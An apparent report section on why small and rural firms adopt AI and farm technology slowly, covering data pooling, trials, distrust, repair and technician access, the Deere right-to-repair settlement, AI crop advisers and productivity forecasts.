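Time savings are often easier to measure than extra sales. If the time needed to process a batch of invoices varies by 20 per cent and a tool cuts it by 30 per cent, a firm should be able to detect the saving by timing fewer than ten batches with the tool and fewer than ten without it. Small firms may therefore find it easier to judge a bookkeeping tool than one that sets prices or chooses stock.

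An owner also doesn't need as much proof as a researcher. If an owner alternated weeks with and without a tool for a year, a tool that raised sales by 3 per cent would appear to help about 71 per cent of the time. That may be enough to justify a $20 subscription, but a tool that lowered sales by 3 per cent would also appear to help about 29 per cent of the time.

### Pooling records

A cooperative of 100 shops could collect the 1,422 shop-weeks in just over 14 weeks. The result would be an average across members, and some might do worse by following it, as the weaker Kenyan businesses did with an AI adviser. Testing whether the effect differed by 3 percentage points between two halves of the membership would take four times as much data, or slightly more than a year.

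Most of the measured results on pooling come from hospitals, which often cannot share patients' records. In federated learning, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the model's settings to a central computer, which combines them and sends them back. *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (2026) tested this at 25 centres. The average ranking score rose from 0.845 with local training to 0.872, matching the score from training on all the records pooled together. Scores improved at 24 of the 25 centres, and the centres with the weakest local models gained most.

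Organizations with a lot of their own data gain less from a shared model. Burkhart and colleagues found that such a model was most useful to hospitals with fewer than about 3,000 examples of their own, and hardly improved on local training at three large hospital systems that used all their data. A cooperative may therefore struggle to attract the members with the most data to contribute. Farmers who joined one would also have to trust whoever holds the records.

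Pooling data can also fail to help the smallest members. In the Tennessee network, the urban centre supplied 88 to 97 per cent of the records, so recalibrating on the combined data gave almost the same result as using the urban centre's own calibration. The 25-centre project adapted the shared model to each centre, which may be why nearly all of them gained. Pooling is also likely to work better among similar small members than in a network where one member supplies most of the data.

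Artificial records are a less reliable substitute for local data than pooled real records. In Brown and colleagues' simulation, the calibration error for the smallest southern hospitals was 0.77 with local data, 0.39 with the best method using artificial records, and 0.16 with pooled real records. In the north-east, however, local data usually worked better than either substitute.

### Public datasets and supplier trials

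Public datasets spread the cost of collecting examples over every supplier that uses them. They tend to be best where good records already exist, as in European countries with official registers of farmland. *A region-wide, multi-year set of crop field boundary labels for Africa* (2024) helps fill one gap, but people drew its boundaries on images too coarse to show the smallest fields. Its developers warn against expecting good results on fields under one hectare, and many of the fields where such a dataset is most needed are that small.

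Trials run by suppliers are the most practical way to learn whether a tool helps small firms. A supplier with 1,422 similar customers could give a new feature to a random half of them and learn in a week what would take one customer 27 years. Large online services already test their own products this way.

A supplier that runs a trial of its own software has a commercial interest in the results and may publish only favourable ones. The software may record how often customers use a feature but not whether they earn more. If most customers in the trial are large, the average result will be a poor guide for small ones. A cooperative or trade association could reduce these problems by agreeing the measure of success in advance and requiring separate results for small firms.

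## When does distrust hold adoption back?

Customers may distrust a tool even after a good trial has shown that it works. They may expect the supplier to use their records against them, or to go out of business and leave them with software that nobody maintains. They may also think the technology is bad for people like them, even if it would help their own business.

| Doubt | Can a trial answer it? | What else could help |
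|---|---|---|
| Does the tool work here? | Yes, if the benefit is large enough to notice | Results from similar users nearby |
| Will the supplier use my records against me? | No, because the harm may come later and out of sight | Enforceable limits in the contract |
| Will the supplier last? | No | Records that a competitor's product can read |
| Is the technology good for people like me? | Only where the worry is about the user's own work or customers | Evidence about jobs, prices and the local area |

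Distrust probably delays adoption most when customers have to pay or hand over records before they see any results. General disapproval of AI seems to matter less, since many people who disapprove of it use it anyway.

### Hybrid corn in Iowa

The classic evidence on farmers' doubts comes from hybrid corn, which seed companies began selling in Iowa in the 1920s. Hybrid seed gave higher yields, but seed saved from the harvest yielded much less, so farmers had to buy new seed every year.

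Iowa State University's *Changing How We Understand Change* describes how the sociologist Bryce Ryan began studying the spread of hybrid corn seed in 1942. His assistant, Neal Gross, was to interview 300 farmers in two communities. Ryan and Gross's *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities* reports that nearly all Iowa farmers took up the seed within little more than a decade, but some started at least ten years before others. Farmers had usually first heard of the seed from a salesman, but it was mainly their neighbours who persuaded them to try it. The farmers answered from memory, though, and people may remember a neighbour's field better than their own calculations about price.

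The economist Zvi Griliches studied whole areas instead of individual farmers. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, summarised the results, which he had first published in 1957. In nearly every area, the share of corn land under hybrid seed followed an S-shaped curve:

P(t) = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

P(t) is the share in year t, K is the level at which it settles, a sets the starting date and b sets the speed. If K is 100 per cent, the share takes four years to rise from 12 to 88 per cent when b is 1, and eight years when b is 0.5.

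The extra corn per acre and the acres of corn per farm, two measures of profit, explained much of why some areas adopted hybrid corn faster than others. Griliches estimated that hybrids raised yields by 15 to 20 per cent almost everywhere. At 15 per cent, land that had produced 50 bushels an acre gained 7.5 bushels, while land that had produced 20 gained only 3. Farmers also notice a large gain sooner than a small one, so profit and doubt are not entirely separate explanations.

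Southern farmers adopted hybrid corn years after Iowa farmers did, but the delay was not necessarily a sign of distrust. Many were late because nobody had yet offered them seed worth buying. Breeders had to develop separate varieties for each climate, and seed companies went first to the areas with the most corn. Good hybrids for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s.

The two sides were partly answering different questions, since the sociologists asked which farmers adopted early and Griliches asked how fast each area adopted. He accepted that personality, education and social surroundings could determine which farmers adopted first, but argued that these differences mostly cancelled out in comparisons between areas. He also admitted that poor farmers were so often on poor corn land that the effects of the two were hard to separate.

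Skinner and Staiger's *Technology Adoption From Hybrid Corn to Beta Blockers* (2005) gives reason to doubt that social differences cancel out. Some American states were consistently early to adopt effective technology, including hybrid corn, tractors and beta blockers, a drug treatment for heart attacks. Early adoption was closely associated with social capital, roughly the strength of civic ties and trust, and with the share of people finishing high school in 1928, but not with income per head. With only about fifty states to compare, however, it is hard to tell whether trust itself mattered. Well-educated states may also have had better public research. Griliches credited the Minnesota and Wisconsin experiment stations with bringing hybrid corn north sooner than market size alone would have.

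A later reanalysis, quoted in the blog post *Diffusion By Learning*, concluded that the spread of hybrid corn was consistent with farmers learning from each other's results. Reluctance to change probably doesn't fully explain the pattern, because if farmers had merely been slow to get around to switching, adoption would have grown fastest at the start, when the most farmers had yet to switch.

### Were the doubters right?

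Many of the farmers who refused early hybrid seed may have made a sound decision. Sutch (2011), in *The Impact of the 1936 Corn Belt Drought on American Farmers' Adoption*, re-examined trials in which Iowa farmers had grown hybrid and ordinary corn in adjacent fields. From 1926 to 1933, the hybrids yielded an average of 9.3 per cent more, well below Griliches's figure. On a typical farm that meant less than four extra bushels an acre.

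In 1932, enough hybrid seed to plant an acre cost about $2. The four extra bushels of corn a typical farmer could expect from it would have sold for about $1.28, because the Depression had pushed the price down to 32 cents a bushel. The farmer would therefore have lost at least 72 cents an acre. At any price above 50 cents a bushel, the extra corn would have covered the cost of the seed.

Pioneer, the largest hybrid seed company, let some reluctant farmers try its seed for free on half their land in return for half of the extra crop. A farmer who gained four bushels an acre kept two, worth 64 cents at the 1932 price, but would have lost 72 cents an acre by buying the seed at full price the next year. The trial could show that the seed raised yields, but farmers still had to work out whether it was worth buying.

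Farmers also had reason to be wary of official advice. Henry A. Wallace, Pioneer's founder, became Secretary of Agriculture in 1933, and his department's 1936 yearbook advertised yield gains of "up to 35 Percent".

The drought of 1936 gave farmers more convincing evidence. The president of another seed company recalled that in many parts of Iowa hybrids had yielded about twice as much as other corn. Sales jumped, and Sutch argues that the revenue funded research into varieties that were clearly better in ordinary years too. If Sutch is right, farmers could have had good reason both to refuse the seed in 1932 and to buy it in 1940.

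### Learning from a neighbour's results

Neighbours often adopt the same technology at about the same time. This may be because they learn from each other, or because they share the same soil, weather and salesman. To tell these explanations apart, Conley and Udry (2010), in *Learning about a New Technology*, asked pineapple growers in Ghana whom they talked to about farming, then tracked how much fertiliser they used and what they earned.

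When someone a grower knew had an unexpectedly good result, the grower adjusted their fertiliser use towards that person's. Inexperienced growers responded most. Farmers showed no such response with maize and cassava, which they already knew how to grow. This pattern fits learning better than imitation, since a grower who was merely copying would have no reason to wait for a good result or to copy only with the new crop. The sample was small, but the method is unusually good at distinguishing learning from imitation.

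Small and rural users may stay doubtful longer because they see fewer results from users like them. For example, the only cheesemaker in a valley can't watch another cheesemaker nearby try an AI ordering system.

### Urban and rural attitudes to AI

More than half of urban Americans think AI is likely to act in the public interest, compared with fewer than 40 per cent of rural Americans, according to Axios' *AI adoption splits along urban-rural lines*, a news report on Microsoft's county figures. The report attributes part of the urban-rural gap in AI use to this difference in trust.

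The attitude figures almost certainly come from a Rutgers University survey of 4,767 adults in October and November 2024. Search Engine Journal's *Who Trusts AI?* reports the results as 53 per cent for urban residents and 38 per cent for rural ones. The university's announcement, by Schumann, reports that confidence was also unusually high among graduates, people earning at least $100,000 and adults under 25. Some of the 15-point urban-rural gap may therefore come from differences in education, income and age.

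A 15-point difference in trust is also too small to explain the whole difference in use, which Microsoft puts at 16.7 points. Even if everyone who trusted AI used it and nobody else did, trust would account for only 15 of those points. If, more realistically, trusting AI made a person 20 percentage points more likely to use it, the difference in trust would account for 3 points, less than a fifth of the gap. The calculation is rough because the two sources cover different age groups and years.

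Democrats' and Republicans' attitudes to AI have changed since 2024. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that by summer 2026 confidence in AI had fallen from 56 to 44 per cent among Democrats and risen from 45 to 56 per cent among Republicans. Rural areas lean Republican, so the rural shortfall in trust may have shrunk since the 2024 survey.

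Someone can also think that AI works and still expect it to do harm. In EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, 15 per cent of rural respondents thought AI would help society more than hurt it, compared with 25 per cent of urban ones. According to the article, new data centres have raised energy demand and utility costs in some rural communities, a complaint that a free month of a chatbot would not address.

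### Rural firms in Britain

British evidence suggests that contact with outsiders may help rural firms adopt AI. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in rural business*, by Dowell, Bowen and Morris, uses a government survey of firms with fewer than 250 employees. In 2023, 7.8 per cent of about 3,000 rural firms had adopted AI in the past year, compared with 10.2 per cent of about 6,450 urban ones. This gap is much narrower than the one Microsoft reports between American counties, but the British figures count firms and the American ones count people.

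Rural firms that had sought information from outside contacts were more likely to adopt AI. For a firm with a 7.8 per cent chance of using AI, the estimates imply that seeking such information raised the chance to about 14 per cent, after accounting for the firm's size, age, sector and search for finance. When Dowell and colleagues also accounted for business planning, past innovation and the effects of Brexit and Covid-19, the chance rose only to about 10.5 per cent. Much of the apparent effect of seeking information therefore came from the kind of firm that does so. Past innovation predicted adoption considerably more strongly than seeking information did.

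The survey asked about outside contacts before it asked about AI, so adopting AI can't have caused the earlier contact. But ambition might lead an owner both to seek advice and to buy new software. Comparing each firm with itself over time would help here, but only one year's survey had adequate data on AI. The study also didn't measure trust, so an outside contact might reassure an owner who doubts AI, or might mention a useful product to one who had never heard of it.

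### What small-business owners say

Sanchez-Moyano and colleagues collected written answers from American small businesses in 2024, and these are better evidence of what owners doubt. Many questioned whether the tools worked. A precision machine shop found AI helpful for simpler work but thought it made too many mistakes for parts that had to be perfect. Another firm had tried using AI to make mock-ups for clients and said "it has not gone well at any point". That firm's distrust came from using AI, so telling it more about AI would probably not reduce it.

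Others worried about their records. One owner wrote that AI companies gained rights to a customer's data "once you let it in the hen house". Concern about confidentiality led health-care businesses to different decisions. Several used AI for marketing but kept it away from patients' information, others avoided it altogether, and some had it write up notes of patients' visits.

Some owners objected to AI's effect on people. A graphic artist feared it would ruin the industry but acknowledged that it could help with quick tasks. Other owners said their customers wanted to deal with a human. A business could test that belief by offering a chatbot to some customers and seeing whether they came back, but the artist can't learn from a trial how AI will affect demand for artists.

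### Who controls farm data?

Farmers have similar concerns about the records their machines collect. A modern combine or sprayer can record where it went, how much it harvested or applied, how much fuel it burned and which parts developed faults. It often sends these records to the manufacturer's online service. The contract largely determines who may use them. If a contractor does the work, the records may go to the contractor's account, so a small farm that hires its machinery may have less control over its data than a large farm that owns it.

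Farmers fear that a supplier could use their records to set prices. Suppose a seed company can tell from yield maps that its seed is worth $30 an acre more than a rival's on one farm and $5 more on another. It could charge the first farm an extra $25 an acre and still keep the customer. Farmers also worry that a landlord might raise the rent after seeing good yields, that traders might profit from early knowledge of the harvest, and that regulators might obtain spraying records.

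In 2014, American farm organisations and technology companies agreed on principles stating that farmers own the information generated on their farms, that companies need their explicit consent to collect it, and that anyone who receives a farm's individual records must accept the same restrictions. A certification scheme called Ag Data Transparent reviews suppliers' contracts and awards a seal. The European Union has had a voluntary code on farm data since 2018, and its Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives users of connected machines a legal right to obtain the data and pass it to another company.

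There is little public evidence that suppliers have used individual farms' records against them. But a farmer who pays $25 too much for seed has no easy way of finding out, so the lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring. There is equally little evidence that the voluntary codes have changed companies' behaviour. Comparing price quotes for similar farms that do and don't share their records would help show whether sharing leads to higher prices. Comparing suppliers' contracts before and after certification would show whether the terms improved, though not whether companies kept to them.

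### If the supplier closes

When a supplier closes, its customers can lose much more than the rest of a month's subscription. The plumbing firm in the earlier example spent $2,900 to set up its scheduling program and then gained $1,640 a year. If the supplier closed after one year, the firm would be $1,260 worse off and would have to move its records again. If the supplier had a 20 per cent chance of closing at the end of each year, the firm's average gain over five years would fall from $5,300 to about $2,600. The program would still be worth buying on average, but an owner with little cash might not accept a one-in-five chance of losing money.

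A supplier's closure poses the least risk when a tool needs little setup. A firm that uses a chatbot to write advertisements, for example, can switch to another the same afternoon. The risk is greatest when equipment depends on one company's software or signal, because the equipment could become useless if that company closes. A low-margin firm of any size may struggle to replace it, and a rural firm may also have trouble finding someone to install the replacement.

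Farmers who planted hybrid corn became similarly dependent on seed companies, because they needed new seed every year. They were less likely to be left without seed if one company failed, because others competed to sell it. Software customers get similar protection if they can export their records in a format that other products can read.

### Does distrust cause low use?

Distrust may keep people from using AI, or they may distrust it because they have never used it. They may also have judged correctly that it would do little for them. A survey taken at one time can't show which explanation is right. Microsoft's chief data scientist, Juan Lavista Ferres, made this point about rural distrust in Route Fifty's *Report shows steady, yet uneven, AI adoption across US* (2026), saying "we are only seeing correlation".

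Repeated surveys by Rutgers University found that the share of Americans who had used a major AI tool rose from 50 to 72 per cent between late 2024 and summer 2026, while confidence in AI stayed at about 46 per cent. Adoption can therefore grow quickly without a general rise in trust. Wider use didn't produce such a rise either, although it may have reassured some people while bad news put others off. Rutgers questioned different people each time, so the surveys can't show how any individual's opinion changed.

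Many people use AI despite their doubts. In a Pew Research Center survey covered by The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), 49 per cent of adults used chatbots and 59 per cent did not trust the companies to manage AI responsibly. At least 8 per cent therefore did both, and the true overlap is probably much larger. Some people have little choice, since nearly a third of employed adults in the Rutgers survey said their job required them to use AI.

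Distrust doesn't explain why Romanians use generative AI less than Danes do. In *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?*, Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen (2026) found that Romanians trusted AI at least as much as Danes did. The researchers thought digital skills and opportunities to use AI for work or education better explained the difference in use. Two countries are too few to establish a rule, but the comparison shows that low use can occur without unusually low trust.

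A supplier could separate the explanations by randomly offering some rural firms a free trial, some an enforceable promise not to share their records, and the rest the usual terms. If the promise raised adoption, fear about records had been holding firms back. If firms given the trial were more likely to pay for the tool afterwards, they had probably been underestimating it. If they tried it properly and then declined to pay, their original refusal was probably sound.

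In an experiment that gave Kenyan business owners a free AI adviser, struggling owners ended up earning less with it, so many of them would have been better off distrusting its advice. The experiment did not measure trust.

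## Who installs, repairs and advises where customers are few?

A buyer who trusts a tool may still need someone to install, repair and explain it. The people who do this work need enough customers within reach to cover their costs, so the break-even rule that sets a minimum size for a farm also sets a minimum number of customers for a repair shop. A two-person design studio in a city can use a repairer who serves hundreds of other firms, and a very large farm can employ its own mechanic. A small farm in a thinly populated district may have neither option.

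### How many people does a plumber need?

Bresnahan and Reiss (1991), in *Entry and Competition in Concentrated Markets*, estimated how many people a town needs to support a business. The first firm of its kind breaks even when the population reaches

S₁ = F / ((P − c) × d)

where F is the firm's fixed cost, P is its price, c is the average running cost of each unit of service, and d is how much an average resident buys. If a repair shop has fixed costs of $60,000 a year and each resident brings in $40 after running costs, the town needs 1,500 residents.

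The two economists did not know any firm's costs, so they used where firms had survived to infer how many people a town needs to support one. They counted the firms in 202 isolated American towns from telephone books and trade lists, and visited some of the towns to check. Each town was at least 20 miles from the nearest place with 1,000 people, so residents could not easily shop elsewhere. If towns of 1,000 usually have a doctor and towns of 300 usually don't, the population needed to support a doctor lies somewhere between. They used a statistical model to estimate it more exactly, allowing for differences in nearby population, growth, income and other local conditions.

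| Business | People needed for a first firm | People needed for a second | Towns with none, out of 202 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyre dealer | About 500 | About 1,300 | 45 |
| Pharmacist | About 500 | About 1,700 | 28 |
| Doctor | 700–900 | 2,200–2,800 | 37 |
| Plumber | 1,400 or more | 2,800 or more | 71 |

A town must more than double in size to support a second tyre dealer, probably because competition lowers prices and each customer then brings in less. But it only has to about double to support a second plumber. These figures come from a version of the model that assumes every firm in a trade has the same fixed costs. In most trades, later entrants seem to have higher fixed costs, so the populations needed for a second firm may be larger.

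Ninety of the towns had no farm equipment dealer. Bresnahan and Reiss could not estimate a threshold for this trade because they found no good measure of its market size. Their data are also decades old, and better roads and online shopping have changed what a small town can support.

Specialists need to cover a larger area because few residents are possible customers. Suppose a technician who services milking robots costs $120,000 a year, including a van and training, and each farm with a robot brings in $3,000 a year after parts. The technician needs 40 such farms, which requires 200 dairy farms within reach if one in five has a robot, or 800 if only one in 20 does. Farmers may therefore avoid robots because there is no technician, which keeps the number of robots too low to attract one. A manufacturer can help by covering a technician's losses for a few years, but it has more reason to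 do so in a district with many likely buyers.

### The cost of distance

Suppose a technician charges $120 an hour, including driving time. A three-hour repair costs $360 next door and $840 if the technician has to drive two hours each way. Distance adds proportionally more to short jobs, so a 20-minute fix costs $40 next door and $520 two hours away. If the technician has to fetch a part and come back another day, the distant three-hour repair costs $1,320.

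Distant customers also take up more of the technician's day. In nine hours, a technician can do three of these repairs in town but only one that is two hours away. A dealer with a queue of broken machines at harvest can satisfy more customers by serving the nearby ones first.

Waiting may cost more than the repair. Suppose a farm has 1,000 acres of ripe wheat worth $300 an acre and loses half a per cent of it each day its combine harvester is idle. A three-day wait costs $4,500, more than five times the $840 bill. A farm with 100 acres loses only $450 but pays the same repair bill. Travel charges are therefore a heavier burden for small farms than for large ones, which lose more money from delays.

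Repairing a milking robot is more urgent. If the robot serves 60 cows that each give $15 worth of milk a day, a breakdown puts $900 of milk at risk daily, and cows that go unmilked can develop udder infections. A farm that kept its old milking parlour can go back to it for a day or two. A farmer with neither a parlour nor a nearby technician might sensibly refuse a robot that would otherwise be profitable.

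### Dealers and technicians

Equipment dealers do most of this work on American farms. They install sensors, calibrate controllers, train operators and update software. In a trade survey reported in Precision Farming Dealer's *Dealers Report Improved Precision Sales and Service Numbers in 2025*, the average dealer had six employees working on precision technology, and 52 per cent of dealers did this work mainly to support the sale and servicing of whole machines. A farmer who seldom buys a new machine is probably a less valuable customer for these dealers.

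Kalva and Janzen's *The People Behind the Machines* (2026) reports that the United States had about 36,830 farm equipment mechanics and technicians in 2023, or roughly two for every 100 farms. The best-supplied fifth of states had about three to seven per 100 farms, and the worst-supplied fifth had one or fewer.

States where more farms use precision agriculture tend to have more technicians per farm, but the link is fairly weak. Differences in use account for about 23 per cent of the variation in technicians per farm and 30 per cent of the variation in their pay. The cause could run either way, since dealers hire where farmers buy equipment and farmers may buy where they can get it repaired. Farm size could also explain part of the pattern, because larger farms have more machinery to repair whether or not they use precision agriculture.

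Dealers have long complained that they can't hire enough technicians. Farm Equipment's *Technician Shortage* reports that 65 per cent of dealers expected unfilled jobs to cost them more than 9 per cent of revenue. That figure is several years old, and dealers have some reason to stress the problem because they lobby for government help with recruitment. Kalva and Janzen conclude that the shortage is real at roughly current wages, but they acknowledge that their comparison of states can't show whether a lack of workers explains the weak correlation they found.

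Technicians' average pay ranged from about $37,000 to $65,000 a year across states, so some dealers could presumably attract more technicians by paying more. Raising pay is harder in remote districts, where technicians spend more time driving and dealers must either charge customers for that time or absorb the cost.

### Who gives advice?

Farmers also get precision services from the retailers that sell them seed, fertiliser and pesticides. The *2025 Precision Agriculture Dealership Survey* (Erickson and Lowenberg-DeBoer, 2025) covered 93 of these retailers, mostly in the Midwest. Of those that spread fertiliser for customers, 84 per cent offered to vary the rate across the field. Of all the retailers, 62 per cent offered soil sampling, down from a peak of more than 90 per cent, and 53 per cent offered help with yield data. The most common of eleven possible obstacles to offering more was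 difficulty finding suitable employees, which 51 per cent reported.

Retailers earn most from services that go with a product they sell. In 2024, 72 per cent of those offering variable-rate fertiliser made a profit on it. But a third of those that helped farmers analyse yield data lost money, even though many owners of yield monitors need help interpreting the data. Retailers can treat such advice as a way to keep customers, but then they have less reason to offer it to farms that buy little. They also have an interest in recommending their own products.

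The finances of these services may have worsened since then, but the evidence is unclear. CropLife (2026) reports that, averaged across all services, the share of retailers at least breaking even fell from 66 per cent in 2024 to 54 per cent in 2026, while the share who did not know rose from 13 to 35 per cent. If the remaining retailers were losing money, their share fell from 21 to 11 per cent.

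Through agricultural extension, state universities employ advisers, many in county offices, who run field trials and answer farmers' questions without selling anything. They generally don't repair machines. Because taxpayers cover the fixed costs, an adviser can work in a county with too few farms to support a private consultant. Griliches credited public experiment stations with a similar role in the spread of hybrid corn.

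Small firms in other trades often have no dealer or extension office to call. They may depend on a freelance technician, a software company's help line or a relative who is good with computers. Distance should matter less for software help than for machinery repairs, because a consultant can set up an accounting program over the internet and serve clients across a state.

### How software can restrict repairs

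Computers control much of a modern tractor, including its engine and hydraulics. A mechanic may be able to fit a new sensor in minutes, but the tractor may not work properly until repair software has registered or calibrated the part. If only authorised dealers have that software, the owner has to call a dealer even when there is a competent mechanic nearby.

Restricting repair software to dealers makes it harder for independent mechanics to stay in business. Suppose a mechanic needs 1,000 hours of paid work a year and each farm needs ten hours of repairs. If the mechanic can do all the repairs, 100 farms are enough. If four of the ten hours require software that only dealers have, the mechanic needs 167. In a district with 120 farms, the restriction would leave farmers without an independent mechanic even for purely mechanical repairs.

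In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American competition regulator, sued the machinery maker Deere over its repair software. State AG Report's *FTC Secures Settlement with Deere & Company* explains that Deere makes the only software tools that can make electronic repairs on its equipment and had kept them for authorised dealers. The FTC alleged that this illegally restricted competition and made farmers pay more and wait longer for repairs. It also alleged that farmers who had to use a dealer for electronic repairs tended to give the dealer other work too.

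Deere settled the case on 8 July 2026. It presented the agreement as reinforcing its existing commitment to farmers who do their own repairs (AgriNews, *John Deere reinforces commitment to diagnostic and repair tools for farmers*, 2026). In April it had settled a separate class action, which it said ended "with no finding of wrongdoing" (Farm Policy News, *Deere Settles Class Action Right-to-Repair Lawsuit*, 2026).

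Ferguson (2026), in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, describes the FTC's settlement with Deere. By 31 December 2026, Deere must offer farmers and independent repairers the same repair tools its dealers have. The price must be fair and reasonable, taking into account what farmers and repairers can afford. Deere must also share any new repair tool once more than half of its American dealer locations have it, and tell dealers not to retaliate against customers who use the tools. The terms last ten years, and the FTC can extend them if Deere breaks them.

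As of early December 2026, the final deadline for the tools is a few weeks away, so it is too soon to know how well the settlement works. The court's approval also took time. The FTC listed the case as pending in late July, and Farm Action's *John Deere Settlement* (2026), a campaign group's guide for farmers, still called the settlement "proposed" on 9 September. Lipton's *Deere Settlement Is a Win for the Right to Repair* (2026) reports that advocates welcomed the agreement but questioned why the government had not gone to trial. A court victory might have pressured other manufacturers, which the settlement does not bind.

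Advocates had been more critical of the class action, in which Deere agreed to pay $99 million. 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement* reports that about $79 million would remain after legal fees, or roughly $395 for each of more than 200,000 farmers. One advocate calculated that a typical 500-acre farm pays more than this for a single dealer visit. However, *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement* (Tsai, 2026) quotes court documents that put the $99 million at 26 to 53 per cent of what farmers had been overcharged since 2018. That implies an average overcharge of about $900 to $1,900 per farmer over eight years, not counting crops lost while machines stood idle. A farm facing a long wait at harvest could gain more from quicker repairs than from cheaper ones.

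Few people seem to use the new tools so far. Tsai also quotes a *Wired* report from September 2026 that Deere's repair software, Pro Service, had about a thousand daily users after a year, and that the company was struggling to make customers aware of it. Daily use is a poor measure of how many farmers benefit, though, because machines don't break down every day. A thousand daily users could mean about 120,000 customers if each used the software on three days a year, or little more than a thousand if most users were independent mechanics who opened it every morning.

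Access to the software is less useful to farmers who can't do repairs themselves and have no independent mechanic nearby.

### What can people do from a distance?

Remote support can replace some visits entirely and make others shorter. It can't replace someone who has to handle the machine:

| Job | Possible from a distance | Needs someone on site |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a fault | Reading fault codes and sensor data | Looking for leaks, wear or damaged wiring |
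| Repairing a machine | Updating software and changing settings | Replacing parts |
| Installing a robot or camera | Configuring the software | Mounting, wiring and safety checks |
| Advising on a crop | Interpreting maps and photographs | Taking soil samples and inspecting roots |
| Setting up office software | Nearly everything | Replacing faulty equipment |

Some repairs do not require a technician on site. A farmer can often change a sensor while an expert explains the steps over the phone. This works less well for heavy or dangerous jobs, and it requires a usable connection at the machine, which may have stopped in a field with no signal.

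Suppose remote support resolves three in ten distant call-outs in 20 minutes for $40 each, and the other seven still cost $840 each. The average cost falls from $840 to $600. With remote diagnosis, the technician can also learn which part to bring, which saves $480 whenever it avoids a second trip.

However, remote support could make it harder to find someone for the work that still has to be done on site. If it handles three of the ten hours of repairs that each farm needs, a local mechanic who needed 100 farms to stay in business would need 143. Remote support is less likely to drive out local mechanics if they provide it themselves, or if manufacturers pay them for the visits it can't replace.

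### AI advisers for farmers

An AI adviser costs almost nothing to consult and can answer at any hour, so it could be most useful where human advisers are far away. Accuracy is the main concern. The model tested in *SAGE* correctly identified 60 per cent of corn diseases when given reference material.

Whether that is good enough depends on the cost of being wrong. Suppose a fungicide costs $25 an acre and saves $60 worth of crop if the diagnosis is right, but nothing if it is wrong. Following the adviser's recommendation to spray makes money on average if the adviser is right more than 42 per cent of the time. At 60 per cent accuracy, the farmer gains an average of $11 an acre.

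A human expert who was right 90 per cent of the time would raise the gain to $29 an acre, $18 more than the AI adviser. On 200 acres, that adds $3,600, enough to pay for a $520 visit from an expert two hours away. On 20 acres it adds only $360, so the farmer would do better with the less accurate AI adviser. Sending a photograph to the expert for $40 might be better than either, if the expert could judge from it and replied in time.

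Retailers who advise farmers are cautious about AI. In the 2024 survey, 45 per cent expected it to improve crop recommendations, but only 16 per cent thought it would reduce their need for staff to give such advice. In 2026, most were concerned that it would miss local conditions. Those already using it used it mainly to analyse images and less often to produce recommendations. Retailers might be reluctant to predict that software will replace them, but their concern about local conditions is consistent with how poorly many models perform in places unlike those in their training data.

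Accurate diagnoses don't necessarily make farms more profitable, because the farmer still has to decide whether to spray and find the right product in time. Besides counting how often farmers asked questions, a trial would need to measure their income, as the Kenyan experiment with an AI business mentor did.

### Public advice for small firms

The United States has a public advice network for small businesses, the Small Business Development Centers, which work with universities and community colleges. According to the Congressional Record, the network and Google launched a programme of AI training, clinics and technical help in September 2024. *Why AI Training is the New Competitive Standard for Small Business* (2026), an article from the network's association, America's SBDC, acknowledges that few small businesses or advisers have the expert guidance to identify which AI tools suit them.

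A second programme, this time with OpenAI, began on 30 September 2026. Mchunu (2026), in *America's SBDC and OpenAI Bet on Local Advisors*, reports that OpenAI will train about 150 advisers, who will run workshops for at least 1,000 small businesses and follow up with the owners. Owners who complete the course get free access to a paid version of ChatGPT. That is about seven businesses per adviser, which should allow time for individual help. But the United States has millions of small firms, so the pilot will reach very few.

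In-person workshops may also be least convenient for the owners with the fewest alternatives. The pilot promises at least one in each participating network, but a network often covers a whole state, so a rural shopkeeper might have to close for a day to attend. Video calls would help owners choose and set up software, and the centres could save visits for those who need someone to look at how the business works.

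OpenAI has a commercial interest in which tools the advisers recommend. Advisers who learn on one company's product may suggest it even when a cheaper one, or none, would suit the business better. The centres could reduce this risk by training advisers on several products and recording how often they recommend buying nothing.

It is too early to know whether the OpenAI pilot helps, and attendance figures won't show whether it does. If more owners apply than the workshops can take, the centres could allocate places by lottery and, a year later, compare the costs and income of owners who got places with those of owners who didn't.

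The U.S. Congress' *AI for Main Street Act* would require the centres to offer information and training on using AI, including how to protect data and comply with regulations. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 395 votes to 14 in January 2026, according to The Lobby's *AI for Main Street Act*. The Senate received it on 26 January, the latest step that BillTrack50 lists.

The bill authorises no extra money, so advisers would have to take time from their other work, such as helping owners apply for loans. Under the bill, the centres would seek out small businesses only "to the extent practical", so they could leave out those that are expensive to reach. The bill will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

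## What does uneven adoption imply for forecasts of AI's economic impact?

A district without technicians or advisers may go years without useful automation, and this may have little effect on national output if the district produces little. Most late adopters are small firms, so the output lost to their delay is usually small relative to their number. The loss is larger when other firms depend on what they supply.

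### The forecasting sum

Many forecasts of AI's economic impact build on a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. For small improvements, an economy's productivity gain is the gain in each sector multiplied by that sector's share of the economy. Forecasters apply it to AI by calculating

gain = Σ vᵢ × wᵢ × cᵢ

where vᵢ is sector i's share of the economy, wᵢ is the share of its work done with AI, cᵢ is the cost saving on that work, and Σ means adding up all the sectors. Suppose business services make up 20 per cent of an economy, do 30 per cent of their work with AI and save a quarter of its cost. They add 1.5 per cent to national productivity. If farming makes up 1 per cent of the economy, does 10 per cent of its work with AI and saves the same proportion, it adds 0.025 per cent.

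Adoption enters through w, which has three parts:

w = e × a × u

Here e is the share of the sector's work that AI could speed up, a is the share of the sector's output that comes from adopters, and u, the intensity of use, is the share of suitable work that adopters do with AI. If e is 60 per cent, a is 50 per cent and u is 20 per cent, then w, the share of the sector's work done with AI, is 6 per cent. A forecaster who used the 50 per cent adoption rate as w would overstate the gain about eightfold.

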